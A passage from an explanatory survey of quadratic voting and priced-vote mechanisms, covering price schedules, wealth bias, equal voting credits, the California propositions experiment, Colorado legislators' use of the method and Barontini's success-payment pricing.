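Shallow schedules need larger electorates because the number of votes people buy responds more strongly to the chance of being pivotal. When Δp halves, a voter buys half as many votes if κ is 2, but only a quarter as many if κ is 1.5. With fewer votes bought, leads are smaller and more of the results depend on chance.

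Voters also have to be able to buy very small fractions of a vote. With 4,000 voters, a κ of 2 and a gain of 4, a supporter buys about a fiftieth of a vote and an opponent about a two-hundredth. If the organiser sold only whole votes, almost no one in a large enough electorate would want to pay the fixed price of a first vote.

### When large purchases stay cheap

Warren Smith (2013) designed two schedules that are quadratic near zero but have a maximum total cost. Smith wanted people to do best by buying one vote for each dollar they have at stake. The price of each vote must then equal the lead it would overturn multiplied by the chance of that lead, as in the expected-externality mechanism. This price rises in equal steps only if all leads are equally likely. If their chances follow a bell curve, so that large leads are rarer than small ones, the price rises at first and then falls towards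 zero.

One of Smith's schedules comes from this bell curve. If b is the price step near zero, its total cost is

C(x) = 2/(πb) × (1 − e^(−πb²x²/4)).

With the 0.1-cent step from the hundred-voter referendum, the price of a further vote peaks at about 48 cents, near the 800th vote.

| Votes | Quadratic schedule | Smith's schedule |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 cents | 5 cents |
| 20 | 20 cents | 20 cents |
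| 1,000 | $500 | $346 |
| 10,000 | $50,000 | $637 |
| 1,000,000 | $500 million | $637 |

The original hundred voters would buy the same votes on either schedule. A voter with $2,000 at stake would never buy more than 2,000 votes on the quadratic schedule, because they would cost more than the stake. On Smith's schedule, the same voter could buy a billion votes for $637, and a rival could respond by buying two billion. Smith calls such schedules "self-invalidating". Their low prices are based on the assumption that large leads are rare, but they make large leads common.

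These schedules have an elasticity of 2 near zero, but they don't meet the conditions of the theorem because their total cost has a maximum. When total cost has no limit, each voter's wealth limits how many votes they can buy, so a large enough electorate produces a lead that nobody can afford to overturn. When there is a maximum, a voter who can afford it can buy enough votes to overturn any lead, however large the electorate.

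The leads can be small. With 4,000 voters, a κ of 2 and a gain of 4, supporters buy about 21 votes in total and opponents about 16. One opponent could cut the proposal's chance from about 99 per cent to less than 1 per cent by buying ten more votes, but on the quadratic schedule this would cost about a hundred times what that opponent stands to lose. If the cost of any purchase were capped at half of what an opponent stands to lose, every opponent would want to buy the ten extra votes.

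The same danger exists on a schedule that meets the theorem's conditions. Suppose the total cost levelled off after one vote and started rising steeply again only after a million. The theorem would apply, but its prediction would be reliable only in an electorate so large that a million votes couldn't change the result. A designer with an electorate of a few thousand or a few million therefore can't ignore the price of large purchases.

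Smith prefers to err in the other direction, with a "procrustean" schedule that is quadratic near zero but on which the cost rises to infinity as purchases approach a fixed maximum number of votes. Smith expects it to lose much of the quadratic schedule's ability to find the side with more money at stake. By Eguia and Xefteris's reasoning, the loss should be small in a large electorate, where nearly everyone buys far less than the maximum. It would be larger in a small electorate, where the maximum would stop some voters from buying as many votes as they wanted.

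### Wealth and concern

V is an amount of money, so it combines how much a voter cares with how easily the voter can part with a dollar. To separate the two, write v for the gain in well-being that the voter would get from winning, and u′(w) for the extra well-being that one more dollar brings to somebody with wealth w. Then

V = v/u′(w),

and in a large electorate a voter's influence is proportional to (v/u′(w))^ρ. A dollar usually matters less to a richer person, so u′(w) is smaller and V is larger.

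If well-being grows with the logarithm of wealth, u′(w) is 1/w and V is v × w. A household with an income of $142,000 is then willing to pay about five times as much as an equally concerned one with $28,000. Eguia and Xefteris calculate that the richer household has about five times the influence under a quadratic schedule and about 1.7 times under a fourth-power one. By the same formula, the ratio is about 26 if κ is 1.5.

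A steeper schedule reduces the effect of wealth, but it reduces the effect of concern by just as much, because (v × w)^ρ is the same as v^ρ × w^ρ. On the fourth-power schedule, a household that cares five times as much as its equally rich neighbour has only 1.7 times the influence.

In the hundred-voter referendum, supporters might have a V of $20 because they care twice as much as the opponents, or because they care equally and are twice as rich. If they care more, the quadratic schedule correctly passes the proposal and the cubic one wrongly rejects it. If they are richer, the opponents have more total well-being at stake, so the cubic schedule is right and the quadratic one is wrong. The purchases are identical in both cases, so they can't show the organiser which schedule is better, and no κ works in both. Eguia and Xefteris note that, in theory, adjusting prices to each voter's wealth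 would remove the bias.

The bias toward the rich doesn't always change the result. If both sides have the same mix of incomes, and how much voters care is unrelated to income, then in a large electorate wealth multiplies each side's votes by the same average factor. Each rich voter still has more influence than a poor one, but the same side wins. The bias is most likely to change the result when the question divides rich from poor, as a vote on taxes might.

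The figures also depend on the assumption that utility is logarithmic. If the value of a dollar fell with the square of income instead, the richer household would have about 26 times the influence of the poorer one under a quadratic schedule, and about 3 times under a fourth-power schedule.

### Flat prices and the cost of taking part

The theorem excludes a flat price because its elasticity is exactly 1, which would make ρ equal to 1/0. The proof also fails, because it requires the price of a small purchase to fall towards zero along with the value of a vote. Eguia and Xefteris describe the limit as the choice of the person willing to pay the most. They cite Casella and colleagues' market for votes as an example, although the person willing to pay the second most sometimes wins control in that market.

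Adding even a small flat charge to a rising schedule can have this effect. Suppose that each vote in the hundred-voter referendum carries a processing fee of 0.2 cents on top of the quadratic price. An opponent now buys eight votes instead of ten and a supporter eighteen instead of twenty, so the result is the same. But if Δp were five times smaller, a vote would be worth 0.2 cents to an opponent and 0.4 cents to a supporter. Supporters would then buy two votes each and opponents none, even if there were a thousand opponents. Near zero votes, the flat part of the bill is larger than the quadratic part, so the elasticity there is 1.

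A fixed cost of taking part, such as an hour spent registering, causes similar trouble. On the quadratic schedule, an opponent pays 5 cents for ten votes worth 10 cents in total, and so gains 5 cents, while a supporter gains 20 cents. As the electorate grows, these gains shrink towards zero but the fixed cost stays the same. Eventually only the people willing to pay the most take part, as with a common fee for a single vote. Eguia and Xefteris suggest having the organiser bear the cost, or requiring a random sample of citizens to vote. The sample could be as small as the square root of the population, or 10,000 people out of 100 million. They concede that requiring people to vote in this way may be unworkable or unwelcome.

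The paradox of voting applies to priced votes too. *Who Will Vote Quadratically?* (Kaplow and Kominers, 2016) cites an estimate that a vote had about a one-in-60-million chance of deciding the 2008 US presidential election. It concludes that people vote mainly for reasons other than swaying the result, such as duty, and that quadratic pricing wouldn't change this.

Such motives don't necessarily make the voters unrepresentative. Kaplow and Kominers study large elections in which turnout depends only on the direct costs and satisfactions of voting, a model they develop further in *On the Representativeness of Voter Turnout* (2020). If those costs and satisfactions are unrelated to people's preferences, the voters are a fair sample of the population at any level of turnout; otherwise, any result is possible.

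A harder problem is how many votes these people would buy. The best purchase might cost a few millionths of a cent, and Kaplow and Kominers think many voters would round it up to about a dollar. If even a modest share of voters did so, their votes would far outnumber those of people who calculated exactly. If everyone spent a dollar, any schedule would give them all equal numbers of votes, so κ would make no difference.

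People with more at stake would probably spend more than others, but not necessarily by as much as the theory predicts. At the high price in Goeree and Zhang's experiment, participants spent roughly the same share of their value. If everyone does this, votes are proportional to V^(1/κ) instead of V^ρ, and only a flat price makes influence proportional to value. Goeree and Zhang tested only quadratic schedules, so people might behave differently on others. If the hundred voters all spent the same share of their value, the proposal would pass only if κ were below about 1.71.

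## Removing wealth: adjusted prices and voting credits

A steeper price schedule cannot reduce the influence of wealth without also reducing the influence of voters' concern about the issue. A designer who wants influence to depend only on concern must charge richer voters more or stop taking money for votes. Both remedies have drawbacks, so whether either is worth adopting depends on how strong the case against money prices is.

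### The case against money prices

One objection is that differences in wealth can let a proposal pass when it does more harm than good. Suppose a dollar matters half as much to each of the forty supporters in the hundred-voter referendum as to each of the sixty opponents, because the supporters are richer. If the proposal passes, each supporter gains 1 unit of well-being and each opponent loses s units. The proposal does more harm than good if 60 × s is more than 40, so if s is above 0.67. But opponents buy only half as many votes per unit of well-being as supporters do, so on a quadratic schedule they win only if 60 × s/2 is more than 40, which requires s above 1.33.

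| Opponent's stake, s | Better result | Quadratic schedule | Majority rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.67 | Passes | Passes | Fails |
| 0.67 to 1.33 | Fails | Passes | Fails |
| Above 1.33 | Fails | Fails | Fails |

Majority rule gives the wrong result in the top row, and the quadratic schedule does in the middle row. So when a question divides rich from poor, theory alone doesn't show which rule is better. The answer depends on how often real referendums fall into each row, which nobody has measured. When views are unrelated to income, the bias usually doesn't change the result.

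Another objection is that citizens should have an equal opportunity to influence major public decisions. This objection would stand even if the quadratic schedule always picked the better result. If two countries went to war for the same good reasons, one after a vote of all its citizens and the other on the orders of an autocrat, people in the second country could still reasonably complain that nobody asked them.

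Equal opportunity doesn't require equal influence. If everyone had the same wealth, someone who bought two votes while a neighbour bought ten would have done so by choice. When wealth differs, ten votes are a larger sacrifice for the poorer voter. A rising schedule never shuts poor voters out completely, since the first fraction of a vote costs almost nothing. But if well-being grows with the logarithm of wealth, a voter with a thousandth of another's wealth has a thousandth of the influence, which is not much better than being shut out.

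The philosopher Michael Walzer gives a broader reason in *Spheres of Justice* (1983). He argues that different goods should be distributed on different grounds, and that it is unjust when people with a lot of one good can convert it into all the others. He thinks money should not buy political power, among other things. If he is right, a well-designed price for votes is no better than a crude one, because any sale of votes turns money into power.

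The historian of Greek democracy Josiah Ober also argues, in *Equality, legitimacy, interests, and preferences* (Ober, 2017), that citizens share the same interest on matters such as national defence, so there are no differences in intensity for prices to reveal. He adds that selling votes fails to show citizens equal respect, which could lead to civil strife, and that once the state takes money for votes, people may feel freer to use money elsewhere in politics, including to buy votes illegally.

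The claim about defence is the weakest, because citizens disagree about when a war is justified and some have far more to lose from one. Still, it points to a problem with pricing votes in money. If people want the same thing and differ only in what they know, the best-informed should have the most influence, but a rich voter may buy extra votes only because they can afford them. The other two points are predictions about how the public would react, and there is no large-scale sale of votes on a rising schedule to test them against.

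### The influence money already has

Posner and Weyl reply that quadratic vote buying should be compared with politics as it is, where wealthy people already buy influence through campaign contributions and lobbying. They argue that wealthy people would do less of this if they could legally buy votes on a quadratic schedule, and that money would have less influence overall.

The quadratic schedule gives big spenders poor value. If x votes cost 0.05 × x² cents, as in one version of the running example, a million dollars buys about 44,700 votes. About 4,470 opponents could match that by buying 10 votes each, which would cost each of them 5 cents, or about $224 altogether. This supports the claim that a few billionaires could not easily buy a large referendum.

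It also weakens the claim that vote purchases would replace other spending. Somebody with a million dollars would probably still spend most of it on advertising, which might change how many votes thousands of other people buy. The sale would then give wealthy people one more way to exert influence. Posner and Weyl's prediction could still be right, but it needs evidence about what donors would do, and the schedule gives them little reason to stop donating.

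The comparison with existing politics doesn't fully answer the objection about equal opportunity either. Lobbying gives the rich an advantage outside the formal rules, whereas a price in dollars would write that advantage into the rules. Majority rule favours no group in advance, but a minority that loses every vote for decades may doubt that its opportunity is equal in any useful sense. Posner and Weyl set out to solve this problem.

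Redistribution is a harder case for them. They suggest treating it as insurance: people don't know how rich they will be, so even those who are doing well now would pay for a safety net. This works to the extent that everyone faces similar risks, but then most people would vote the same way and majority rule would do just as well. Where people already know which side of a transfer they are on, a priced vote has no basis for choosing, because the total gains equal the total losses. Suppose the proposal in the hundred-voter referendum has passed, and a second referendum asks whether each of the forty supporters should pay $15 so that each of the sixty opponents receives $10. Each side has $600 at stake, so the vote is a tie on a quadratic schedule, whereas majority rule would approve the compensation by 60 to 40.

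Economists sometimes answer that taxes should deal with inequality and other decisions should follow willingness to pay. That would be reasonable if the tax system were designed so well that an extra dollar did equal good in anybody's hands. Few people think any country is close to this, and voters also have to decide on the taxes.

### Scaling prices to wealth

The buyer's rule shows how to correct the price. As before, v is the voter's gain in well-being from winning, and u′(w) is the well-being that one more dollar brings to somebody with wealth w. The i-th vote is worth Δp × v in well-being, and paying for it costs the voter u′(w) times the price. Suppose the organiser divides the price by u′(w), so that each voter pays c(i)/u′(w) dollars. The voter then buys the i-th vote as long as

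Δp × v ≥ u′(w) × c(i)/u′(w) = c(i).

Wealth cancels out, so if c(i) rises in equal steps, each voter buys votes in proportion to v, and the side with more total well-being at stake wins. Lalley and Weyl's uniqueness theorem also carries over, so for price-taking voters, only a quadratic schedule scaled in this way always gives that result.

If well-being grows with the logarithm of wealth, 1/u′(w) equals w, so everyone pays the same percentage of their wealth for the same number of votes. One vote might cost a millionth of a voter's wealth, two votes four millionths and three votes nine millionths.

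In the hundred-voter referendum, these prices can distinguish supporters who care twice as much as opponents from supporters who care equally but are twice as rich. The two cases look identical on an ordinary schedule. In the first case, everyone faces the original prices, which rise by 0.1 cents a vote, and the proposal rightly passes by 800 votes to 600. In the second, the supporters' prices rise by 0.2 cents a vote, so they stop at ten votes each, like the opponents, and the proposal rightly fails by 600 to 400.

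To adjust prices for wealth, the organiser has to know every voter's wealth and how the value of a dollar changes with wealth, whereas an ordinary quadratic sale requires no information about the voters. A government that collects income tax has some information about wealth, though a retired couple with a large house and a small pension would look poor on their tax return. How the value of a dollar changes with wealth is partly a moral judgement, because it involves comparing the good a dollar does for different people.

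The correct price adjustment depends heavily on how quickly the value of a dollar falls as income rises. Depending on that rate, the household with an income of $142,000 should pay about 5 or about 26 times as much per vote as the household with $28,000. If an organiser charged 26 times as much when 5 was correct, the richer household would have only a fifth of the poorer one's influence.

A price set as a percentage of income would also be zero for anyone with no income. A student with rich parents and no earnings could have unlimited votes for free, so the organiser would need a minimum price. Some citizens might also resent a wealth test for voting, even one that favours the poor.

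### Equal credits for many referendums

The other remedy replaces money with voting credits. The organiser gives every voter the same number of credits, which voters can spend only on votes in a set of referendums. Because credits have no other use, each voter spends all of them and decides how to divide them among the referendums.

Each voter has a budget of B credits, and x votes in a referendum cost x² credits. In referendum k, a voter has value Vₖ and pivotality Δpₖ, and buys xₖ votes. The voter wants to maximize the sum of Δpₖ × Vₖ × xₖ while the sum of xₖ² equals B.

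At xₖ votes, a little more of a vote costs 2xₖ credits per vote, so the next credit spent there brings an expected gain of

Δpₖ × Vₖ/(2xₖ).

If this were higher in one referendum than in another, the voter could gain by moving a credit between them. Under the best plan it is therefore the same everywhere, which makes xₖ proportional to Δpₖ × Vₖ. Using up the budget then gives

xₖ = √B × Δpₖ × Vₖ/N,

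where N is the square root of the sum of (Δpₖ × Vₖ)² over all the referendums. Casella and Sanchez (2020), in *Democracy and Intensity of Preferences*, derive this formula for the case in which pivotality is the same in every referendum, and credit the model to Weyl.

On a flat schedule, where x votes cost x credits, each extra credit spent on referendum k brings the voter Δpₖ × Vₖ, however many credits they have already spent on it. The voter therefore does best by spending every credit on the referendum where Δpₖ × Vₖ is highest.

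Suppose a voter has 25 credits and values two issues at 3 and 4, and a vote is equally likely to change the outcome on either. The last column shows the sum of votes times value, which the voter wants to maximise.

| Schedule | Plan | Votes on the issue worth 3 | Votes on the issue worth 4 | Votes × value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quadratic | In proportion to value | 3 | 4 | 25 |
| Quadratic | Same credits on each | 3.54 | 3.54 | 24.7 |
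| Quadratic | All on one issue | 0 | 5 | 20 |
| Flat | In proportion to value | 10.7 | 14.3 | 89.3 |
| Flat | All on one issue | 0 | 25 | 100 |

Buying 3 votes on one issue and 4 on the other uses the quadratic budget exactly, because 3² + 4² = 25. If a vote on the issue worth 3 were twice as likely to be decisive, the voter would treat that issue as worth 6 and buy about 4.2 votes on it and 2.8 on the other.

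### What credits can't measure

If all of a voter's values are five times as high, N is five times as high too, and the votes don't change. Being rich raises a person's willingness to pay on every issue by the same factor, so credits remove the effect of wealth without the organiser knowing anybody's income. But caring more about everything also raises every value by the same factor, so credits remove that difference too. A voter with values of 300 and 400 buys 3 votes and 4 votes, the same as a voter with values of 3 and 4.

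So credits measure how a person ranks issues against each other, and the result on one question depends on what else is on the ballot. Suppose each voter in the hundred-voter referendum has 25 credits to spend across the proposal and one other question, and an extra vote is equally likely to change the result on either.

| Value of the other question | Votes per opponent on the proposal | Votes per supporter | Total against | Total for | Result |
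|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $20 to opponents, $10 to supporters | 2.24 | 4.47 | 134 | 179 | Passes |
| $10 to opponents, $20 to supporters | 3.54 | 3.54 | 212 | 141 | Fails |
| No other question | 5 | 5 | 300 | 200 | Fails |

The proposal is worth the same to everybody in all three rows. In the first, each side cares most about a different question, and the votes match the totals of $600 and $800. In the second, supporters care twice as much about both questions, but credits can't reflect this, so the result is the same as a head count. A single referendum with credits is an ordinary majority vote, since voters have nothing else to spend their credits on.

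Casella and Sanchez point out that the problem disappears if N is similar for everyone, for instance because the number of issues is very large. A long ballot helps average out people's particular interests, but not differences in how much they have at stake in politics generally. People who depend on public services, for example, may have more at stake. A designer can also regard the cancellation as a merit, on the principle that each person's interests should count equally in total. That position is coherent, but it gives up the aim of comparing how much different people stand to gain.

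Credits meet the demand for equal opportunity, and Ober has no objection to this version of quadratic voting. The legal scholars Eric Posner and Nicholas Stephanopoulos have proposed it for American elections. Citizens would receive credits at 18 and regular top-ups after that, which they could spend on referendums and on local or national races. The proposal leaves open how often the top-ups would come and how long people could save credits.

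The theory is also less complete than it is for money prices. The formula assumes that the chance of a vote being decisive stays the same however many votes a person buys, and Casella and Sanchez noted in 2020 that nobody had analysed the equilibrium of quadratic voting across several elections.

### Storable votes and four California propositions

Casella had earlier proposed storable votes, which use a flat schedule and give every voter the same budget. In a large electorate, voters should put all their spare votes on one issue, as the table for 3 and 4 shows. Casella and the statistician Andrew Gelman therefore simplified the scheme by giving everybody an ordinary vote on each proposition, plus one bonus vote to add wherever they like.

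In May 2016 Casella and Sanchez tested this design and a simplified quadratic one on 647 Californians recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. They used four propositions then being prepared for the November ballot. One would restore bilingual teaching in public schools, and another would make police check immigration status and report undocumented immigrants. A third would lengthen the time before teachers could get tenure, and the fourth would require a public vote on large infrastructure projects. Participants said how they would vote and divided 100 points among the propositions by importance. The researchers then randomly assigned them to one of the two schemes. Removing unusable responses left 306 people in the storable-votes group and 313 in the quadratic group.

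Members of the quadratic group could cast four votes with a weight of 1, three with a weight of 1.2, two with a weight of 1.5 or one with a weight of 2, with no more than one vote per proposition. These weights are close to those of an exact quadratic budget, which would be 1, 1.15, 1.41 and 2. For each proposition that passed under the scheme, the researchers promised $250 to an organisation supporting it.

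In both groups, all four results were the same as under majority rule. The immigration measure failed narrowly each time, by 124.6 to 124.4 in the quadratic vote. To see what might happen in other electorates, Casella and Sanchez drew 10,000 random samples from each group, and then from the two groups combined. They tried several assumptions about behaviour, ranging from what participants did to what they should have done in theory. The table gives averages over these assumptions. "Share of possible gain" is 0 if coin tosses decide everything and 100 per cent if the side with more points always wins.

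| | Storable votes, own group | Quadratic, own group | Storable votes, combined | Quadratic, combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least one minority victory | 35% | 30% | 18% | 34% |
| Share of possible gain, majority rule | 71% | 94% | 89% | 89% |
| Share of possible gain, new scheme | 85% | 98% | 94% | 97% |
| Welfare losses among cases with a minority victory | 11% | 31% | 14% | 13% |

The first two columns are hard to compare because majority rule happened to do much better in the quadratic group. In the combined sample, quadratic voting gave minorities nearly twice as many victories as storable votes did, but many of the extra victories brought only small gains. None of the differences in average gain is statistically significant. With participants' actual choices, storable votes recovered 29 per cent of what majority rule had lost, and quadratic voting recovered 64 per cent. However,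 minority victories came with welfare losses 28 per cent of the time under storable votes and 36 per cent of the time under quadratic voting.

Participants concentrated their votes too much. In the quadratic group, 40 per cent chose the single heavy vote, although only 24 per cent should have, given their points. Casella and Sanchez found that the quadratic scheme did better if everyone also had an ordinary vote on each proposition, a change that makes it more like storable votes.

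The welfare measure is a more important limitation here than the choice of participants. Everybody had exactly 100 points, so a person who cared intensely about all four propositions counted for no more than one who barely cared about any. The test shows that both schemes can use information about priorities, but not how much either loses by ignoring overall concern, because the welfare measure leaves that out too.

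Storable votes did almost as well as quadratic voting in the combined sample. This is consistent with Lalley and Weyl's warning that flat schedules lead to dictatorship, because the warning is about voters who never run out of credits, and someone with a single bonus vote can't outbid anybody. The main weakness of a flat schedule with a small budget is that it records only each voter's top priority, so values of 3 and 4 produce the same votes as values of 1 and 100. The ordinary votes limit the damage. In the running example, the proposal passes by 80 votes to 60 if supporters spend their bonus votes on it and opponents spend theirs on the other question. Without ordinary votes, it would pass with no votes against, even with a thousand opponents.

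A separate survey, *Quadratic Voting in the Wild* (Quarfoot and colleagues, 2017), asked Americans about ten political issues. Some participants used a standard seven-point scale of agreement, some used quadratic credits and some used both. About two-thirds of each group finished the survey, so the arithmetic didn't drive people away. Those using credits took about a third longer, mostly because they revised their answers. Many people who had chosen an end of the seven-point scale bought different numbers of votes from one another, and those who bought more were more likely to ask for more information about the issue. Most of the researchers worked for or advised Collective Decision Engines, the company that made the software, and Posner and Weyl had founded that company to commercialise quadratic voting. The survey decided nothing, so participants also had no reason to think about whether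 their votes would change an outcome.

### Colorado's legislators

The best-documented public use of quadratic voting began in Colorado's House of Representatives. In 2019, according to The Colorado Sun (2019), more than 100 bills costing over $120 million in total were competing for about $40 million. The year before, each House Democrat had cast 15 votes for 15 bills, which produced "this big blob" of bills with similar totals, as Representative Chris Hansen put it. After a mutual friend put Hansen in touch with Weyl, the caucus tried quadratic voting.

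BloombergQuint reported in *A New Way of Voting That Makes Zealotry Expensive* that 41 Democrats voted anonymously by computer on 107 bills, each with 100 tokens to spend. A member could cast ten votes for one bill or one vote for each of 100 bills, and nobody spent all their tokens on one bill. A bill on the gender pay gap came first, and health care bills took five of the top ten places.

Some important bills ranked low, including referendums on sports betting and on ending taxpayer refunds. Hansen told The Colorado Sun that members had sensibly saved their tokens because those bills would get funding anyway. If so, they were following the formula, under which members buy few votes when those votes are unlikely to be pivotal, however much they value the issue. A low total therefore doesn't prove that members thought a bill unimportant.

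Hansen judged that the caucus "got a better signal with less noise". But the trial had no control group, and Hansen said many of the bills would have received money under any procedure. The poll was advisory, and party leaders still funded some low-ranked bills, such as an overhaul of sales tax collection. Senate Democrats ranked their favourite bills that year, and Senator Rachel Zenzinger found this more straightforward and the outcome similar.

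Quadratic voting spread within Colorado's state government. RadicalxChange's *Quadratic Voting in Colorado* describes how groups of state agencies used it to set priorities in 2020. The foundation supplied the software and promotes the idea, so its account is not neutral. One task force considered 19 proposals and found strong support for a new behavioural health agency, which the governor endorsed. The governor's office didn't adopt some other results, which disappointed participants. Democrats in both chambers used the method in 2021, and Senate Republicans joined them in 2022.

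By March 2023, Colorado Democrats were ranking 140 bills, according to KUNC's *Transparency concerns linger after Colorado Democrats release secret survey results* (2023). They published the totals, which they had withheld in earlier years, but not each member's votes. That July, a non-profit, the Public Trust Institute, and a co-plaintiff sued. In January 2024, the Denver District Court found quadratic voting lawful in itself and useful when time was short. But RadicalxChange had collected the ballots, reported only the totals and destroyed the individual records. The court held that this amounted to a meeting on public business, which state law requires to be open. The judge barred legislators from using the method "without full transparency", as Roberts reports in *Lawmakers' use of anonymous 'quadratic voting' system violates Colorado's open meetings law*.

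In April 2024 Colorado House Democrats voted on their priorities under a new process that replaced the quadratic system, according to Goodland's *The votes are in and here's what Colorado lawmakers want to spend*. They also dropped the secrecy, according to KUNC's *Colorado Democrats eliminate secrecy from bill ranking survey and reveal spending priorities* (2024). Hansen had valued anonymity because it let members vote for what they wanted without political pressure. But legislators owe the public an account of their votes, so anonymity conflicts with open government. Citizens in a referendum owe no such account, so they could spend their credits by secret ballot.

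## When extra votes change the odds unequally

Most of the results so far treat pivotality as one fixed number, which can only be an approximation because a probability stops at 1.

A vote's chance of being pivotal also depends on how close the race is, since one more vote changes the result only if the other votes are tied or nearly tied. When a side is far behind, a voter's first vote for it adds very little to its chance of winning. A later vote that brings it level adds much more, and once a win is almost certain, further votes again add very little. If p(i) is the voter's chance of winning with i votes bought, the i-th vote adds Δp(i) = p(i) − p(i − 1).

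### Barontini's hundred voters

Barontini works out these numbers in a simple model. Each of a hundred voters independently votes yes with the same probability, y, and yes needs at least 51 votes to win. A buyer who wants yes to win buys i of the hundred votes. The buyer wins if at least 51 − i of the remaining 100 − i voters vote yes.

The i-th purchase changes the result only if that vote would otherwise have been a no and would have left the buyer exactly one vote short. Therefore

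Δp(i) = (1 − y) × the chance that exactly 51 − i of the other 100 − i voters choose yes.

The table gives the results for an evenly split electorate and for one that leans towards no.

| Votes bought | Chance of winning, y = 50% | Added by the last vote | Chance of winning, y = 40% | Added by the last vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 46.0% | – | 1.7% | – |
| 1 | 50.0% | 4.0 points | 2.2% | 0.5 points |
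| 10 | 82.9% | 2.9 points | 16.6% | 2.9 points |
| 19 | 97.8% | 0.7 points | 57.8% | 5.4 points |
| 30 | 99.98% | 0.02 points | 96.8% | 1.4 points |

In the even race, the chance of winning starts at 46 per cent rather than 50 because a tie counts as a defeat, and the early votes raise that chance the most. When support is 40 per cent, the nineteenth vote raises the chance of winning ten times as much as the first.

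Barontini considers a buyer whose research shows only that support lies between 40 and 50 per cent, and who wants a better than 80 per cent chance of winning. He reads from a graph that the buyer needs between 9 and 23 votes. The correct range is 10 to 24, because 9 votes give a 79.9 per cent chance when support is 50 per cent, and 23 give 77.8 per cent when it is 40 per cent.

In this model a bought vote replaces somebody else's, as in a private sale. If an official seller added new votes to the hundred ballots instead, the range would be 9 to 29. The upper figure is higher than with replacement because, at 40 per cent support, a replaced ballot was more likely to be a no than a yes, so replacing it does more than adding a vote.

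### Charging for the chance of winning

If votes differ in what they add, the number of votes is a poor measure of influence. Barontini measures a voter's influence by the total rise in the chance of winning, p(i) − p(0), and looks for prices that make it proportional to value. The voter should stop where

p(i) − p(0) = K × V.

K is measured here in probability per dollar, rather than in votes per dollar as in his derivation for constant pivotality, so K = 0.01 means one percentage point of influence for each dollar of value.

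He then requires the price of a vote to be proportional to the chance it adds, so c(i) = Δp(i) × g(i) for some rising function g. Under the buyer's rule, the voter takes the i-th vote as long as Δp(i) × V is at least Δp(i) × g(i), which is the same as V ≥ g(i). Purchases stop where V = g(i), and to make that the desired stopping point, g(i) must be (p(i) − p(0))/K. The price is therefore

c(i) = Δp(i) × (p(i) − p(0))/K.

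If every vote adds the same Δp, then p(i) − p(0) is Δp × i and the price becomes (Δp²/K) × i. The price rises by the same amount with each vote, so the ordinary quadratic schedule is a special case.

Adding up the prices from the first vote to the i-th gives

C(i) = ([p(i) − p(0)]² + Δp(1)² + … + Δp(i)²)/(2K).

The separate squares arise from selling whole votes and become negligible if the units are small enough. This leaves the square of the gain in probability, divided by 2K, which is why Barontini calls the scheme "quadratic success payments".

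His printed formula for the total mistakenly sums p(i) instead of Δp(i). In the even race with K = 0.01, a voter with $20 at stake buys five votes for $2.37, raising the chance of winning by 19.9 percentage points. Under the printed formula, those five votes would cost about $505.

In the even race, the price of each successive vote rises until the tenth and then falls. If K is 0.01, the tenth vote costs $1.09 and the twentieth costs 31 cents. The falling price doesn't encourage anyone to keep buying, because what each vote adds falls faster than its price.

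### Choosing K

A voter can raise the chance of winning by at most 1 − p(0), the gap between the starting chance and certainty. K × V must therefore stay below 1 − p(0), so the prices work only for voters whose V is below (1 − p(0)) / K. A voter above that limit keeps buying until the win is certain. A smaller K raises the limit, but it also raises every price, so people with different modest stakes buy the same number of whole votes, often none.

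Here is what a single buyer would do in the even race.

| | K = 0.01 | K = 0.002 | K = 0.0005 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price of the first vote | 16 cents | 79 cents | $3.17 |
| Highest V within the limit | $54 | $270 | $1,080 |
| Votes bought if V is $10 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Votes bought if V is $20 | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| Votes bought if V is $40 | 11 | 2 | 0 |
| Votes bought if V is $100 | 51 | 5 | 1 |
| Votes bought if V is $200 | 51 | 11 | 2 |
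| Votes bought if V is $1,000 | 51 | 51 | 16 |

With K at 0.01, the schedule separates people with $10, $20 and $40 at stake, but anyone with $54 or more at stake buys a guaranteed win. With K at 0.0005, even a voter with $1,000 at stake stops short of a guaranteed win, but nobody with less than about $80 at stake buys anything.

Barontini suggests setting K so that the limit exceeds the sum of all the players' values, plus a margin for people the organiser did not foresee. Otherwise someone with a large stake could arrive early and take most of the available influence. If the forty supporters from the running example, with $800 at stake between them, faced this price list, K would have to be below about 0.0007, and none of them would buy a vote. The organiser could reduce the rounding by selling tenths or hundredths of a vote, which Barontini's formulas allow if the smaller unit counts as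 one, but the upper limit would remain.

### What the organiser would have to know

Unlike an ordinary quadratic schedule, Barontini's prices depend on a forecast of the vote, and a wrong forecast can do serious damage. Suppose the organiser sets prices for an even race with K at 0.01, but support is really 40 per cent. The first vote costs 16 cents and adds half a percentage point to the chance of winning, which is worth 10 cents to a supporter with $20 at stake. A supporter who considered one vote at a time would decline it. But all 51 votes together cost $15.40 and turn a 1.7 per cent chance into certainty, which is worth $19.66. This supporter should therefore buy all 51, while one with $10 at stake should buy none, so influence is no longer proportional to value as the scheme intended.

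Even when the forecast is correct, extra votes can improve one side's odds much more than the other's. At 40 per cent support, the no side starts with a 97.3 per cent chance of winning, so its voters can raise that chance by at most 2.7 percentage points. Barontini wants one K for the whole market, because otherwise two people with equal values could have different influence. With K at 0.01, the limit would be $98 for a supporter and $2.71 for an opponent. The two sides would also need different price lists, even if the organiser did not want to favour either.

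The most basic problem is that p(i) depends on what other people buy. If K is 0.01, two supporters with $40 each in the even race should each gain about 40 percentage points. The first to arrive buys 11 votes and raises the chance of a yes to 85.5 per cent, which leaves only 14.5 points for the other. The organiser would have to know everyone's purchases to set the prices, but the purchases depend on the prices.

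Making gains in probability proportional to value is also a doubtful goal. The number of votes settles the referendum, and in the even race a keen voter needs disproportionately many votes to get a proportional gain. With K at 0.01, somebody with $50 at stake buys 16 votes. Six people with $10 each have more at stake in total but buy only 12 votes between them, so they lose. They would still lose, by about 15 to 17, if voters could buy fractions of a vote. A designer who wanted votes to be proportional to value would instead make the price proportional to Δp(i) × i. That price also reduces to the quadratic schedule when pivotality is constant, and setting it takes just as much information.

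### Voters who anticipate one another

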